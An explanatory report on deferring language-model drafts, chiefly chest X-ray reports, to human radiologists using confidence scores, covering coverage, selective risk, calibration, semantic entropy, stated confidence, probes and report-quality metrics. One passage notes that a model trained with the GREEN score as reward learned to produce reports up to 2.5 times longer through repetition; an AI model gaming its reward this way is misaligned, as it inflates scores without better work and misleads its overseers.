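# Selective deferral to humans using calibrated confidence scores for generated text

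## What does it mean to defer generated text to a human?

Selective deferral divides work between a language model and a human expert. The model drafts a text for every case, such as a report on an X-ray, a summary of a patient's file or an answer to a question. Each draft gets a confidence score, a number that should be higher when the text is more likely to be right. Drafts with high scores go straight to the reader, and the rest go to an expert. If the score identifies the doubtful drafts, experts can spend their time on those. How well this works depends on the quality of the score and on what the expert does with the drafts they receive.

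### One chest X-ray, from image to reader

Suppose a patient comes to hospital with a cough and a fever. A radiographer takes the images, and the hospital's computer sends them, with the doctor's reason for the examination, to a model that writes the findings section of the report. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) presents such a model, ConRad, built on MedGemma, a medical model from Google that takes images and text as input. After writing the findings, ConRad rates its confidence in the section as a whole with a whole number from 0 to 10, which is divided by ten to give a score between 0 and 1.

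Say the draft describes clear lungs and a little fluid on the left side, with a score of 0.6. The hospital has put its deferral threshold, the score below which a text goes to a human, at 0.8. The draft falls short, so it joins a radiologist's worklist, and the radiologist looks at the images and corrects the draft, rewrites it or signs it as it stands. With a score of 0.9 the same draft would have gone to the treating doctor, and no radiologist would have seen it. (Bani-Harouni and colleagues propose a more cautious use, in which radiologists consult the score to choose which reports and sentences to check closely. They did not try out the release of unread reports.)

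The draft depends partly on chance. A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, gives the example of a model that, after the words "The study found that", might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", 3% to "students", and smaller shares to thousands of others. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until it draws a marker that ends the text. Every draw affects all the later ones, so two runs on the same X-ray can diverge at a single word, and one report may mention fluid while the other does not. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. Low values favour the most likely tokens, and at zero the program always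 takes the most likely one.

Even at temperature zero, repeated runs can differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of this variation to the way servers process requests in batches. Batch size changes with traffic, which changes the order in which the chip adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. tianpan.co's *temperature zero is not determinism* (2026) cites the company's measurement that 1,000 identical requests to one large model at temperature zero produced 80 different texts, which first diverged at around the 103rd token. A hospital therefore can't assume that the same X-ray will always yield the same report or the same score. The variation can also be useful, because a model whose answers change from run to run is probably unsure, and several confidence scores, including semantic entropy, measure this variation.

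### Ten reports and a threshold

The table uses ten invented reports, sorted by score, to define the remaining terms. In this example, a radiologist has compared each one with a reference report, which is the expert's own report on the same images, and marked it right or wrong. The last three columns show the results when the threshold equals that row's score, so that the system releases that report and all those above it.

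| Report | Confidence score | Right or wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Overall error if the radiologist corrects every deferred mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | right | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 0.93 | right | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 0.90 | right | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| D | 0.84 | wrong | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| E | 0.80 | right | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| F | 0.71 | right | 60% | 17% | 10% |
| G | 0.62 | wrong | 70% | 29% | 20% |
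| H | 0.55 | right | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| I | 0.41 | wrong | 90% | 33% | 30% |
| J | 0.30 | wrong | 100% | 40% | 40% |

Coverage is the share of cases whose text goes out without deferral. With the threshold at 0.70, reports A to F go out and coverage is 60%. *RadAnnotate* (2026) gives an example from practice, a system that labels the findings in existing radiology reports. Its thresholds let 140 of 255 reports through automatically, a coverage of 55%. At two minutes a report, this cut the manual work from 510 minutes to 230.

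Selective risk is the error rate among the released texts. One of the six released reports, D, is wrong, so the selective risk is 17%. D is a confident error, meaning a wrong text with a high score, so the threshold does not defer it to a human.

Overall error is the error rate over all ten cases, including the four that went to the radiologist. Three of those four drafts are wrong. If the radiologist corrects all three, only the error in D remains and the overall error is 10%. If the radiologist misses one, it is 20%. If the radiologist signs all four without reading them, it is 40%, the same as with no deferral, but the selective risk is still 17%. Readers therefore can't tell how many errors reach patients from a study that reports only selective risk.

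In symbols, let $c_i$ be the score of case $i$, $n$ the number of cases and $\tau$ the threshold. Coverage $\phi$ and selective risk $R$ are then

$$\phi(\tau)=\frac{\#\{i: c_i\ge\tau\}}{n},\qquad R(\tau)=\frac{\#\{i: c_i\ge\tau \text{ and text } i \text{ is wrong}\}}{\#\{i: c_i\ge\tau\}},$$

and if $h$ is the share of deferred cases that are still wrong once the human has finished, the overall error is

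$$E(\tau)=\phi(\tau)\,R(\tau)+\bigl(1-\phi(\tau)\bigr)\,h(\tau).$$

Most of the technical literature is about making $R$ small. It has much less to offer on $h$, which depends on people.

Scores are calibrated when they match how often the reports are right. For example, about eighty of a hundred reports with a score of 0.8 should be right. The ten scores in the table average 0.70, but only six of the ten reports are right, so the scores are somewhat too high overall. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures miscalibration by grouping cases with similar scores into bins and averaging the gap between mean score and accuracy across the bins. With the five highest-scoring reports in one bin and the five lowest-scoring in another, the ECE is about 0.10.

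Discrimination depends only on the order of the scores. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct report scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table has 24 pairs of one correct and one incorrect report, and the correct report scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.83.

A threshold selects reports by the order of their scores. If every score in the table is halved and the threshold is halved too, the same six reports go out, although the calibration is far worse. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian et al., 2026) makes the same point about recalibration in general, which can't improve the coverage available at a given error rate if it keeps the cases in order. Calibration matters when someone wants to read the score as a probability, for example to weigh the harm of a missed error against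 the time a radiologist would spend on review.

### The risk-coverage curve

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. For the ten reports, it starts at 40% risk with everything released and falls to 17% at a coverage of 60%. It then climbs to 25% at a coverage of 40% before dropping to zero. The climb occurs because raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.84 sends two correct reports, E and F, to the radiologist, while D, which is wrong, is still released. With thousands of cases the curve is smoother, but confident errors raise it in the same way. An uninformative score would give a roughly flat line at 40%, and a perfect one would keep the risk at zero until all six correct reports had been released.

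A hospital that tolerates errors in 20% of released reports would get a coverage of 60% here, and one that tolerates 5% would get 30%. The 30% figure comes from three reports, too few to trust it for the next hundred patients.

One version of ConRad scores each sentence separately, and Bani-Harouni and colleagues report its results at several confidence thresholds. An automatic judge found that the reference reports supported 42% of the 6,317 sentences ConRad wrote for the test cases. Keeping only sentences with a confidence of 8 or more left a third of them, of which 56% were supported. At a confidence of 10, 64% were supported, but only 53 sentences were left. Support rose with confidence but never came near a level at which anyone would release the text unread. MedGemma's own stated confidence, before the extra training, did worse, with support rising only from 43% to 45% however high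 the threshold was set.

Some curves have no usable point. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues asked eight models whether single slices of brain scans showed a tumour or other gross abnormality, and had each model state its confidence. This yes-or-no task should be easier than writing a report. On scans from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, no threshold kept errors among the released answers to 5% or less for any model, even when the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the results. With 10% errors allowed, Gemma-4-12B could release answers for 24.4% of the slices, and no other model could do so for more than 2.5%. Gemma-4-12B's average confidence was 0.969 when it correctly reported an abnormality and 0.970 when it wrongly did so, so a threshold on that score can't separate the two. Many models also gave hundreds of slices the same confidence, such as 0.90, so any threshold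 releases either all of those answers or none.

### Refusals, warnings and full review

Deferral is easily confused with other cautious behavior, such as refusal. Deferral requires a human to take over the case, whereas a refusal can leave the user with an "I don't know" and nobody assigned to it. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as the refusal to answer and gives three grounds for it: the question may have no clear answer, the model's confidence may be too low, or an answer may conflict with human values such as safety or privacy. Of these, deferral uses only low confidence. This report uses "abstention" for any withholding of an output, whether or not a human then takes over.

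A warning also differs from deferral, because the user still receives the text. *BreastXAgent* (2026) describes a system that classifies breast density and writes a report on it. At a confidence of 0.85 or more, the user gets a full report. Between 0.70 and 0.85, the report includes a phrase such as "moderate confidence", and below 0.70 it includes a disclaimer and avoids describing the image in detail. Coverage is always 100%, and the reader has to decide how to handle the uncertainty. Wen and colleagues would count a cautious answer with a disclaimer as a kind of abstention, so their survey uses the word more broadly than this report does.

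At the other end, a human reviews everything and coverage is zero. *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees* places selective prediction between the two regimes it describes in American regulation at the time: a few low-risk medical programs ran without supervision, while a clinician was expected to oversee every use of the others. Under full review, a confidence score can still save some of the radiologist's attention by moving doubtful reports up the list or marking weak sentences, but the radiologist reviews every report.

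### From bank cheques to medical exams

The idea began with machines that read cheques. In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, published a design for recognising printed characters, reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). Chow's machine would calculate the probability of each possible character from the print signal and name the most probable one only if its probability reached a set fraction of the total. Otherwise it would reject the character. Chow proved that this rule gives the lowest error rate for any given rejection rate, provided that the designer knows the statistics of the smudges and noise, but admitted that these are usually hard to estimate. El-Yaniv and Wiener's *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010) gave the subject its modern form, as a trade-off between coverage and risk. It also proved that, even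 with noise-free data, a system that must never err can't in general guarantee any coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied risk-coverage curves to deep neural networks in 2017, as *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) recounts, and from 2018 other researchers began to optimise the model and the human expert together. Language models produce free text, which can be partly right, so Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues' *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2025) plots the average quality of the texts that remain after rejection instead of an error rate.

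An early medical example comes from *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced Google's Med-PaLM. The researchers tested a related model, Flan-PaLM, on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The model answered each question 41 times, and the confidence score was the number of runs that agreed on an answer. Flan-PaLM's accuracy on the whole set was 67.6%. When the researchers withheld the 45% of questions with the least agreement, accuracy on the rest reached 82.5%, which is a selective risk of 17.5% at a coverage of 55%. If accuracy over all questions was about the same with 41 runs, the model had answered roughly half of the withheld questions correctly, so an expert taking them over would have spent about half the effort on answers that needed no correction.

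Singhal and colleagues called the analysis preliminary, and the model is now several generations old. Exam questions suit the method unusually well because agreement among 41 letter answers can simply be counted, while two written reports hardly ever match word for word. No human answered the deferred questions, so the experiment measures selective risk but not the overall error of the model and human together.

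## How is a confidence score computed from a language model?

The choice of confidence score depends first on access to the model. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can read the probability of every token and the activations, which are the numbers the network's layers compute to produce each token. A customer of a commercial service may get only the text. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, could not compute all their scores for GPT-3 because OpenAI's interface gave probabilities for only the five most likely tokens at each step.

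The table also gives the compute each method needs, as a multiple of the compute needed to generate the text once. The multiples for stated confidence, P(True) and semantic entropy come from *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which compares methods on models that take images and text.

| Score | How a program gets it | Access needed | Cost |
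|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, token entropy | From probabilities the model computes while writing | Token probabilities | 1× |
| Stated confidence | The model writes a number or phrase with its answer | Text only | 1× |
| P(True) | The model judges its own answer in a second step | Probability of one token | 2× |
| Semantic entropy | The model writes ten more answers, and a program groups them by meaning | Token probabilities, or text only for the discrete version | 11× |
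| Agreement between samples | The model writes ten more answers, and a program compares them | Text only | 11× |
| Probe | A small classifier reads the activations | Activations and a training set | About 1× once trained |

### Token probabilities

The cheapest score is a by-product of writing. Multiplying the probabilities of the $N$ tokens, each of which depends on the input $x$ and the tokens before it, gives the probability of the whole text $s$:

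$$P(s\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(s_i\mid s_{<i},x).$$

This sequence probability shrinks with length. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35 and twenty give 0.12, although the model is equally confident at every step. Length normalisation corrects for this by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them up, which brings both texts back to 0.9 per token. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) notes that the correction has had some success in experiments but has little theory behind it. Averaging can also hide uncertainty about an important word. If a model gives "left" and "right" a probability of 0.5 each in a twenty-token sentence and gives every other token a probability of 1, the normalised probability is still 0.97.

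Token-level entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability across all possible tokens at each step, whereas sequence probability uses only the probability of the token drawn. The formula is $-\sum p\ln p$, measured in nats. Two tokens at 50% each give 0.69 nats, while one at 99% and one at 1% give 0.06. To score the whole text, a program averages the entropy over all steps or takes the highest value.

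Wording is a bigger problem than length. Suppose a model that reads a chest X-ray assigns 90% probability to a little fluid on the left side and 10% to no fluid. It splits the 90% evenly among ten phrasings, but always writes the alternative as "No effusion". Each phrasing that reports fluid then has a probability of 9%, so the most probable single text is "No effusion", at 10%.

Predictive entropy, the entropy over all the texts a model could write, has the same weakness:

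$$\mathrm{PE}(x)=-\sum_{y}P(y\mid x)\ln P(y\mid x).$$

Entropy is a sum over every possible text, which is too many to compute, so programs estimate it from a sample of the model's outputs. Each phrasing $y$ counts as a separate outcome, so a model that is certain of a finding but could word it in many ways appears uncertain. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that machine translation researchers encountered this problem before large language models existed.

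Sequence probability can perform poorly as a confidence score. Ren and colleagues tested it on answers from PaLM 2, a Google model, to questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The AUROC was 0.40, worse than chance, and length normalisation raised it only to 0.50. TruthfulQA is a hard test for this score because a model likely assigns high probability to popular falsehoods.

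### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's possible answers to a question vary in meaning. Kuhn and colleagues proposed it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it in *Nature* in 2024. The computation has four steps.

1. The model answers the same question several times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers at temperature 1.
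2. A second model judges whether two answers entail each other, meaning that if either is true, so is the other. If so, they go into the same group. Entailment in one direction isn't enough: "a small left effusion" entails "an effusion", but the reverse doesn't hold.
3. The program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group $c$.
4. It computes the entropy over the groups.

In symbols,

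$$P(c\mid x)=\sum_{s\in c}P(s\mid x),\qquad \mathrm{SE}(x)=-\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\ln P(c\mid x).$$

Ten answers won't cover every meaning the model might produce, so the program rescales the group probabilities to add up to one. Discrete semantic entropy uses counts instead of token probabilities. If $n_c$ of $M$ answers fall into group $c$, then $P(c\mid x)\approx n_c/M$. This method therefore works on models that return only text.

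Take the X-ray again, with the question whether there is fluid around the lungs. The model gives ten answers, no two worded alike. Seven report a little fluid on the left, two report none, and one reports fluid on the right. The discrete version gives

$$-(0.7\ln 0.7+0.2\ln 0.2+0.1\ln 0.1)=0.25+0.32+0.23=0.80\text{ nats}.$$

If every wording counts as distinct, the ten answers each have probability 0.1 and the entropy is $\ln 10=2.30$. The extra 1.50 nats come entirely from differences in phrasing within the groups. If all ten answers had put the fluid on the left, semantic entropy would be zero, but the entropy over wordings would still be 2.30. High semantic entropy indicates doubt, so a system that uses it defers the cases above its cut-off.

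Grouping the answers takes additional computation, even though the program compares each new answer only with the first member of each existing group. Ten answers require 18 entailment judgements when all agree and up to 90 when none do. The model that judges entailment also needs the question as input, because "Paris" entails nothing without a question such as "What is the capital of France?" Farquhar and colleagues tried DeBERTa, a small model trained for entailment, and several general-purpose models. They chose GPT-3.5, whose judgements agreed well with those of human raters.

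### The question-answering results of 2024

Farquhar and colleagues tested each of six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of 400 questions: trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google searches and school mathematics. For each question, the model also wrote one answer at a low temperature, and they used each score to predict whether that answer was wrong.

| Score | Average AUROC |
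|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings ("naive entropy") | 0.691 |
| Probe on the activations | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy performed well across model families and sizes, with average AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.81. The discrete version did about as well as the full one and doesn't need token probabilities, so the method can also be used on commercial models that don't provide them.

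Farquhar and colleagues used a setting that favoured what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, a model sometimes named the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. The models had to answer from memory, in one sentence. The researchers withheld the passages that come with some of the questions, because with them the models made too few mistakes to study. Mistakes that a model repeats every time have low semantic entropy and are covered in a later section.

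Grouping can also wrongly separate compatible answers. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered 1998 in some samples and 1 October 1998 in others. The full date entails the year but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the program put them in separate groups and flagged a confabulation. Of the three sampled answers printed in the paper, one gives the year and two give the full date, so their entropy is 0.64 nats instead of the zero they would have as one group. A radiology model that sometimes writes "effusion" and sometimes "small effusion" could be wrongly flagged for the same reason.

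Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, add that the groups can depend on the order of the answers, because entailment judgements are noisy and not always transitive. Their method instead lets an answer belong partly to several groups. They report that this gives steadier scores, particularly with few samples.

### Asking the model: P(True) and stated confidence

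Kadavath and colleagues introduced a confidence score called P(True) in 2022. The model writes an answer, then receives a second prompt that contains the question and the answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability the model assigns to the token for "true". Because the verdict has only one form, its probability isn't split among different wordings.

Versions differ in what else the prompt contains. Farquhar and colleagues included the other sampled answers and up to twenty solved examples with the correct verdict, so their version needed both sampling and labelled data. Ren and colleagues got better results with the plain form, which leaves out the other answers. On TruthfulQA, PaLM 2 reached an AUROC of 0.74 with the plain form and 0.69 with the other candidate answers in the prompt. GPT-3 reached only 0.48 with the plain form.

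How well P(True) works depends on the model. Vashurin and colleagues found it mostly no better than random in two models with 7 and 12 billion parameters. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, compared two sizes of Qwen3, a more recent model from Alibaba, on trivia questions. P(True) reached 0.65 with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.86 with 4 billion. Size alone can't explain the difference between the studies, since the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 is smaller than both models on which P(True) did poorly. Those two models had not been trained to follow instructions, which may be part of the reason.

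An even simpler method is to have the model state its confidence next to its answer, as ConRad does with scores from 0 to 10. If the model states its confidence in words, a program has to convert a phrase such as "I am not very sure" into a number, perhaps 0.3, using a fixed table or another model.

The way a model is asked for its confidence affects the quality of the score. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared 24 methods that need only text. Across three sets of open questions and four models, asking for a number after a chain of reasoning gave an average AUROC of 0.72, and asking for confidence in words gave 0.70. The best single request, at 0.77, asked for several candidate answers with probabilities that add up to one, including a share for "none of the above". Wang and Zhang suggest that this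 helps because the model has to compare alternatives rather than grade a single answer.

The most common problem with asking a model to state its confidence is overconfidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, gave close to the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether their answers were right or wrong. Token entropy from the same run separated right from wrong answers substantially better. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* reports that better prompts don't reliably fix overconfidence, though averaging over several samples can help.

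### Agreement between samples

The simplest agreement score is the share of samples that give the same answer, as with Flan-PaLM's exam questions. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) extracted the final number, letter or pass-fail result from each of five samples and computed the entropy over those results. On 130 prompts, the AUROC ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Semantic entropy did no better, but this was almost certain to happen because they grouped answers for these tasks by exact match, which makes the two scores practically the same. The experiment still shows that structured answers don't need an entailment model.

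Entropy computed from five samples is a coarse score. The samples can form only seven combinations of group sizes, so the entropy has seven possible values and many cases get the same score.

For free text, a program can compute a score from the similarity of every pair of answers. One such score, Deg, adds up how strongly each answer agrees with all the others. Another, EigV, is roughly a count of the distinct meanings among the answers, but it can be a fraction. In Wang and Zhang's version, the similarity of two answers is the average of the entailment probabilities in the two directions. A full date and the year alone would have a similarity near one half, whereas semantic entropy would count them as either the same or different.

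Semantic entropy measures uncertainty about a question, so every answer to that question gets the same value. In the X-ray example, the uncertainty is 0.80 nats whether the radiologist's draft belongs to the group of seven or says that there is no fluid. A score that compares the draft with the samples would give 0.7 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. This is an advantage for deferral because the hospital releases one particular draft. SelfCheckGPT, another method in Wang and Zhang's comparison, compares the draft with the samples in this way.

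### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier, usually a logistic regression, that takes the activations at one token and predicts whether the answer is right. Training one requires questions with known answers. Once trained, it adds almost no computation to generating the text.

The probe in the *Nature* experiment scored 0.687 on average, and it did worse when the training questions came from a different set than the test questions. A hospital should also expect worse results when its patients or scanners differ from those in the training data.

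In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a probe to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. For each training question, they stored the model's activations from a single answer, then sampled ten more answers and computed their semantic entropy. They divided the entropies into high and low at the point that best separated the two clusters, and trained the probe to predict whether a question's entropy was high or low. This training needs no correct answers, so any collection of questions will do. On new tasks, these probes detected errors better than probes trained on correctness, but not as well as full sampling, which takes ten times the computation. Some of the signal is already present at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, so in principle a system could send a case to a human without drafting a text.

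Probes may also catch errors that sampling can't. On TruthfulQA, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.92 for probes and 0.58 for semantic entropy from five samples. Models repeat common misconceptions consistently, so their answers hardly vary, with an average semantic entropy of 0.06 for right answers and 0.12 for wrong ones. The *Nature* study found that semantic entropy did better than probes on ordinary questions. The better method seems to depend on whether the model's mistakes vary from run to run and on how closely the training data resemble the cases in use.

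### Which scores lead now

No confidence score performs best in every setting, but the length of the answer explains much of the difference. Vashurin and colleagues took outputs from two models on question answering, translation and summarisation, and grouped them by length in characters. They evaluated the scores with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 when a score ranks outputs no better than chance and 1 when it ranks them perfectly.

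| Score | 1–2 characters | 25–85 | 139–210 | 211–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Average token entropy | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Deg | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.63 |

Sequence probability is the best choice for one-letter answers, which have only one wording, and it needs no extra computation. Longer answers can be phrased in more ways, and for them the scores that compare meanings are the better choice. The columns differ in task as well as length, since the shortest outputs come largely from multiple-choice questions and the longer ones from other tasks.

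Ou and colleagues found similar results in 2026. Across the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models, Deg and EigV had the best overall rank when the models answered without writing out their reasoning, followed by sequence probability. Results on individual tasks were quite different from this overall ranking. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on trivia, where answers are short, sequence probability reached an AUROC of 0.85 and semantic entropy 0.75. On programming problems, semantic entropy fell to 0.47, while BSDetector, which combines agreement between samples with the model's assessment of its own answer, reached 0.76. On school mathematics, no score exceeded 0.64.

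In Wang and Zhang's comparison, semantic entropy no longer leads, even on open questions. With five samples it averaged 0.761, against 0.782 for Deg and 0.783 for SelfCheckGPT. The best single request for stated confidence averaged 0.771 without any sampling, and averaging that stated confidence over five samples raised the average to 0.825. The top method, SteerConf, reached 0.826. It requests confidence under prompts that range from cautious to bold, and lowers the confidence score if the answers or stated confidences change between prompts. Results varied widely by model and task. For GPT-5-mini on trivia, the single request scored 0.83 and semantic entropy 0.71, but for DeepSeek-V3.2 on questions about a conversation, the single request scored 0.68 and semantic entropy 0.79.

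Combining stated confidence with agreement also helps in reasoning models, which write a long chain of working before they answer, so each extra sample takes a lot of compute. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three of these models on 17 tasks, mostly multiple choice, in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. Their combined score is the unweighted average of the share of samples that agree and the model's stated confidence in the majority answer.

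| Subject | Stated confidence, 1 sample | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Both combined, 2 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Science and engineering | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Humanities | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Combining both signals over two samples did better on average than using either signal alone over eight. For health questions, which the table counts under science, the combination reached 0.76 with two samples and 0.78 with eight, so two samples gave most of the benefit. Law was the weakest subject. The combination reached 0.65 there with two samples, and agreement over eight samples did slightly better.

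The models in these comparisons are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, so the ranking may have changed. Ou and colleagues found that P(True) and stated confidence improved with model size within each family, and Farquhar and colleagues had earlier suggested that P(True) might catch up in very capable models.

There is less evidence from models that take more than text, but it bears more directly on X-ray reports. On LLaVA-Bench, a set of open-ended questions about images with long answers, *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* finds that sampling scores based on meaning perform best by a wide margin. Stated confidence stays near chance in AUROC, and P(True) is the alternative that takes less compute. For models that take audio input, *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) finds that semantic entropy and its discrete version are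 the most consistently strong, and predictive entropy is usually the weakest. A hospital that can generate ten extra drafts per image would therefore do best to start with a score that compares meanings. It would first have to break each report into smaller pieces, because two full reports almost never entail each other.

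## What counts as an error in a long report, and which part of it gets the score?

A hospital has to decide what makes a report right before it can measure calibration or selective risk. An exam answer is right or wrong, but a chest X-ray report may contain ten statements, of which eight are right, one gives the wrong size and one is invented. It may also leave out something the treating doctor needed to know.

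### Comparing a draft with a radiologist's report

Researchers usually compare the draft with a reference report. Suppose the reference reads "Small left pleural effusion. Heart mildly enlarged. No pneumothorax." A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung, and a pneumothorax is air that has leaked into the same space. One draft puts the effusion on the right and otherwise copies the reference. Another gets every fact right but replaces "Heart mildly enlarged" with "Mild cardiomegaly", which means the same thing. The table applies three common measures to these invented drafts.

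| Measure | Draft with the wrong side | Draft with different words |
|---|---|---|
| CheXbert F1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RadGraph F1 (entities only) | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| GREEN | 0.67 | 1.00 |

CheXbert is a classifier that labels a report for 14 common chest X-ray observations, such as effusion or an enlarged heart. F1 combines precision (the share of the draft's labels that are also in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's labels that are also in the draft). Both drafts get full marks because the labels don't record the side. They also omit size and any disease outside the list.

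RadGraph identifies the body parts and observations in a text, labels each observation as present, uncertain or absent, and records relations between them, such as where an observation is located. *EditGRPO* (2025) describes the comparison as literal, so "cardiomegaly" doesn't match "heart" and "enlarged". This harmless rewording therefore loses more points than naming the wrong side of the chest, an error that could lead a doctor to insert a needle on that side.

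Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, trained a language model to list the findings on which two reports agree and to count six types of error: an invented finding, a missing one, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier image that the reference doesn't make, and a missing comparison. The model also sorts errors into significant ones, which could change a clinical decision, and insignificant ones. Only the significant errors enter the score:

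$$\text{GREEN}=\frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings}+\text{significant errors}}.$$

The draft with the wrong side has two matched findings and one significant error, so its GREEN score is 2/3. *RadAgent* (2026) points out that the score can drop sharply when the reference lists many normal findings and the draft focuses on abnormal ones. Repetition can also raise the score. When other researchers used GREEN as a training reward, it favoured reports up to 2.5 times as long, mostly because of repeated content.

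*RadEval* (2025) compared such measures with radiologists' counts of significant errors and found GREEN the most reliable single measure. RadGraph scores had no statistically significant relation to the counts, and CheXbert scores were higher for reports with more errors. All three are still in use, for example in *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026). *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) introduced a newer measure that extracts the findings from both reports, matches them and grades each difference. On 624 drafts released with *RadEval*, its rank correlation with the radiologists' counts was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is more than twice the figure for the best earlier measure, but still far too low for the measure to replace a radiologist.

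### Errors that would change a patient's care

A wrong word can be trivial or dangerous. For example, *ReEvalMed* (2025) counts changing a "mildly enlarged" heart to a "severely enlarged" one as a significant error, but does not count changing "severe" enlargement to "moderate-to-severe" as one.

How much a finding matters also depends on the patient. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) takes the patient's age and the reason for the examination into account. Calcium in the aorta, for example, is expected at age 75 but may need action at 25. The measure weights an urgent finding 1, a non-urgent finding that needs action 0.5, a minor one 0.25, and an expected or benign one 0. If a patient has a moderate effusion and a tension pneumothorax, which can kill within minutes, a draft that reports only the effusion scores 0.5/1.5 = 0.33. One that reports only the pneumothorax scores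 1/1.5 = 0.67. GREEN would give both drafts 0.5, because each has one match and one significant error.

Baharoon and colleagues tested several measures on 30 difficult comparisons on which three chest radiologists agreed. CRIMSON ranked the drafts as the radiologists did in all 30, GREEN in 10, CheXbert in 8 and RadGraph in 5. The researchers designed the test around the principles behind CRIMSON, so its perfect score is less informative than the low scores of the others.

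Radiologists' judgement is the standard for all these measures, and radiologists disagree. Six radiologists counted the errors in 200 drafts for a public dataset. Ostmeier and colleagues calculated that two of them differed on average by 0.83 significant errors per draft. Corbière and colleagues had a language model rewrite CT reports and plant up to seven errors in each, all meant to be significant. Two radiologists read each of the 300 drafts without knowing which errors were planted. They logged 1,582 errors over the 600 readings but rated only 29% of them as significant. The rank correlation between the two radiologists' counts was 0.69 for all errors but only 0.40 for significant errors.

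A hospital that counts every discrepancy would therefore find about 2.6 errors per reading in these drafts, and one that counts only significant errors would find about 0.8. Selective risk also requires a yes-or-no verdict on each report, so anyone who uses a graded measure such as GREEN has to pick a cut-off. A stricter cut-off raises the reported risk even though the reports are the same.

The reference report can be incomplete too. Radiologists keep reports short and may write "congestive heart failure" without mentioning the enlarged heart that usually comes with it. Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, note that a reader often can't tell whether an unmentioned finding was absent or just not written down. Most measures treat unmentioned findings as absent, so they penalize a draft that correctly mentions the enlarged heart as if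 the finding were invented.

### Ten sentences at 95%

Suppose a report has ten sentences, each 95% likely to be right, and that an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. The probability that the report has no error is

$$0.95^{10}\approx 0.60.$$

If each sentence is independently right 95% of the time, a twenty-sentence report has a 36% chance of containing no errors. For a ten-sentence report to have a 95% chance of containing no errors, each sentence would have to be right 99.5% of the time.

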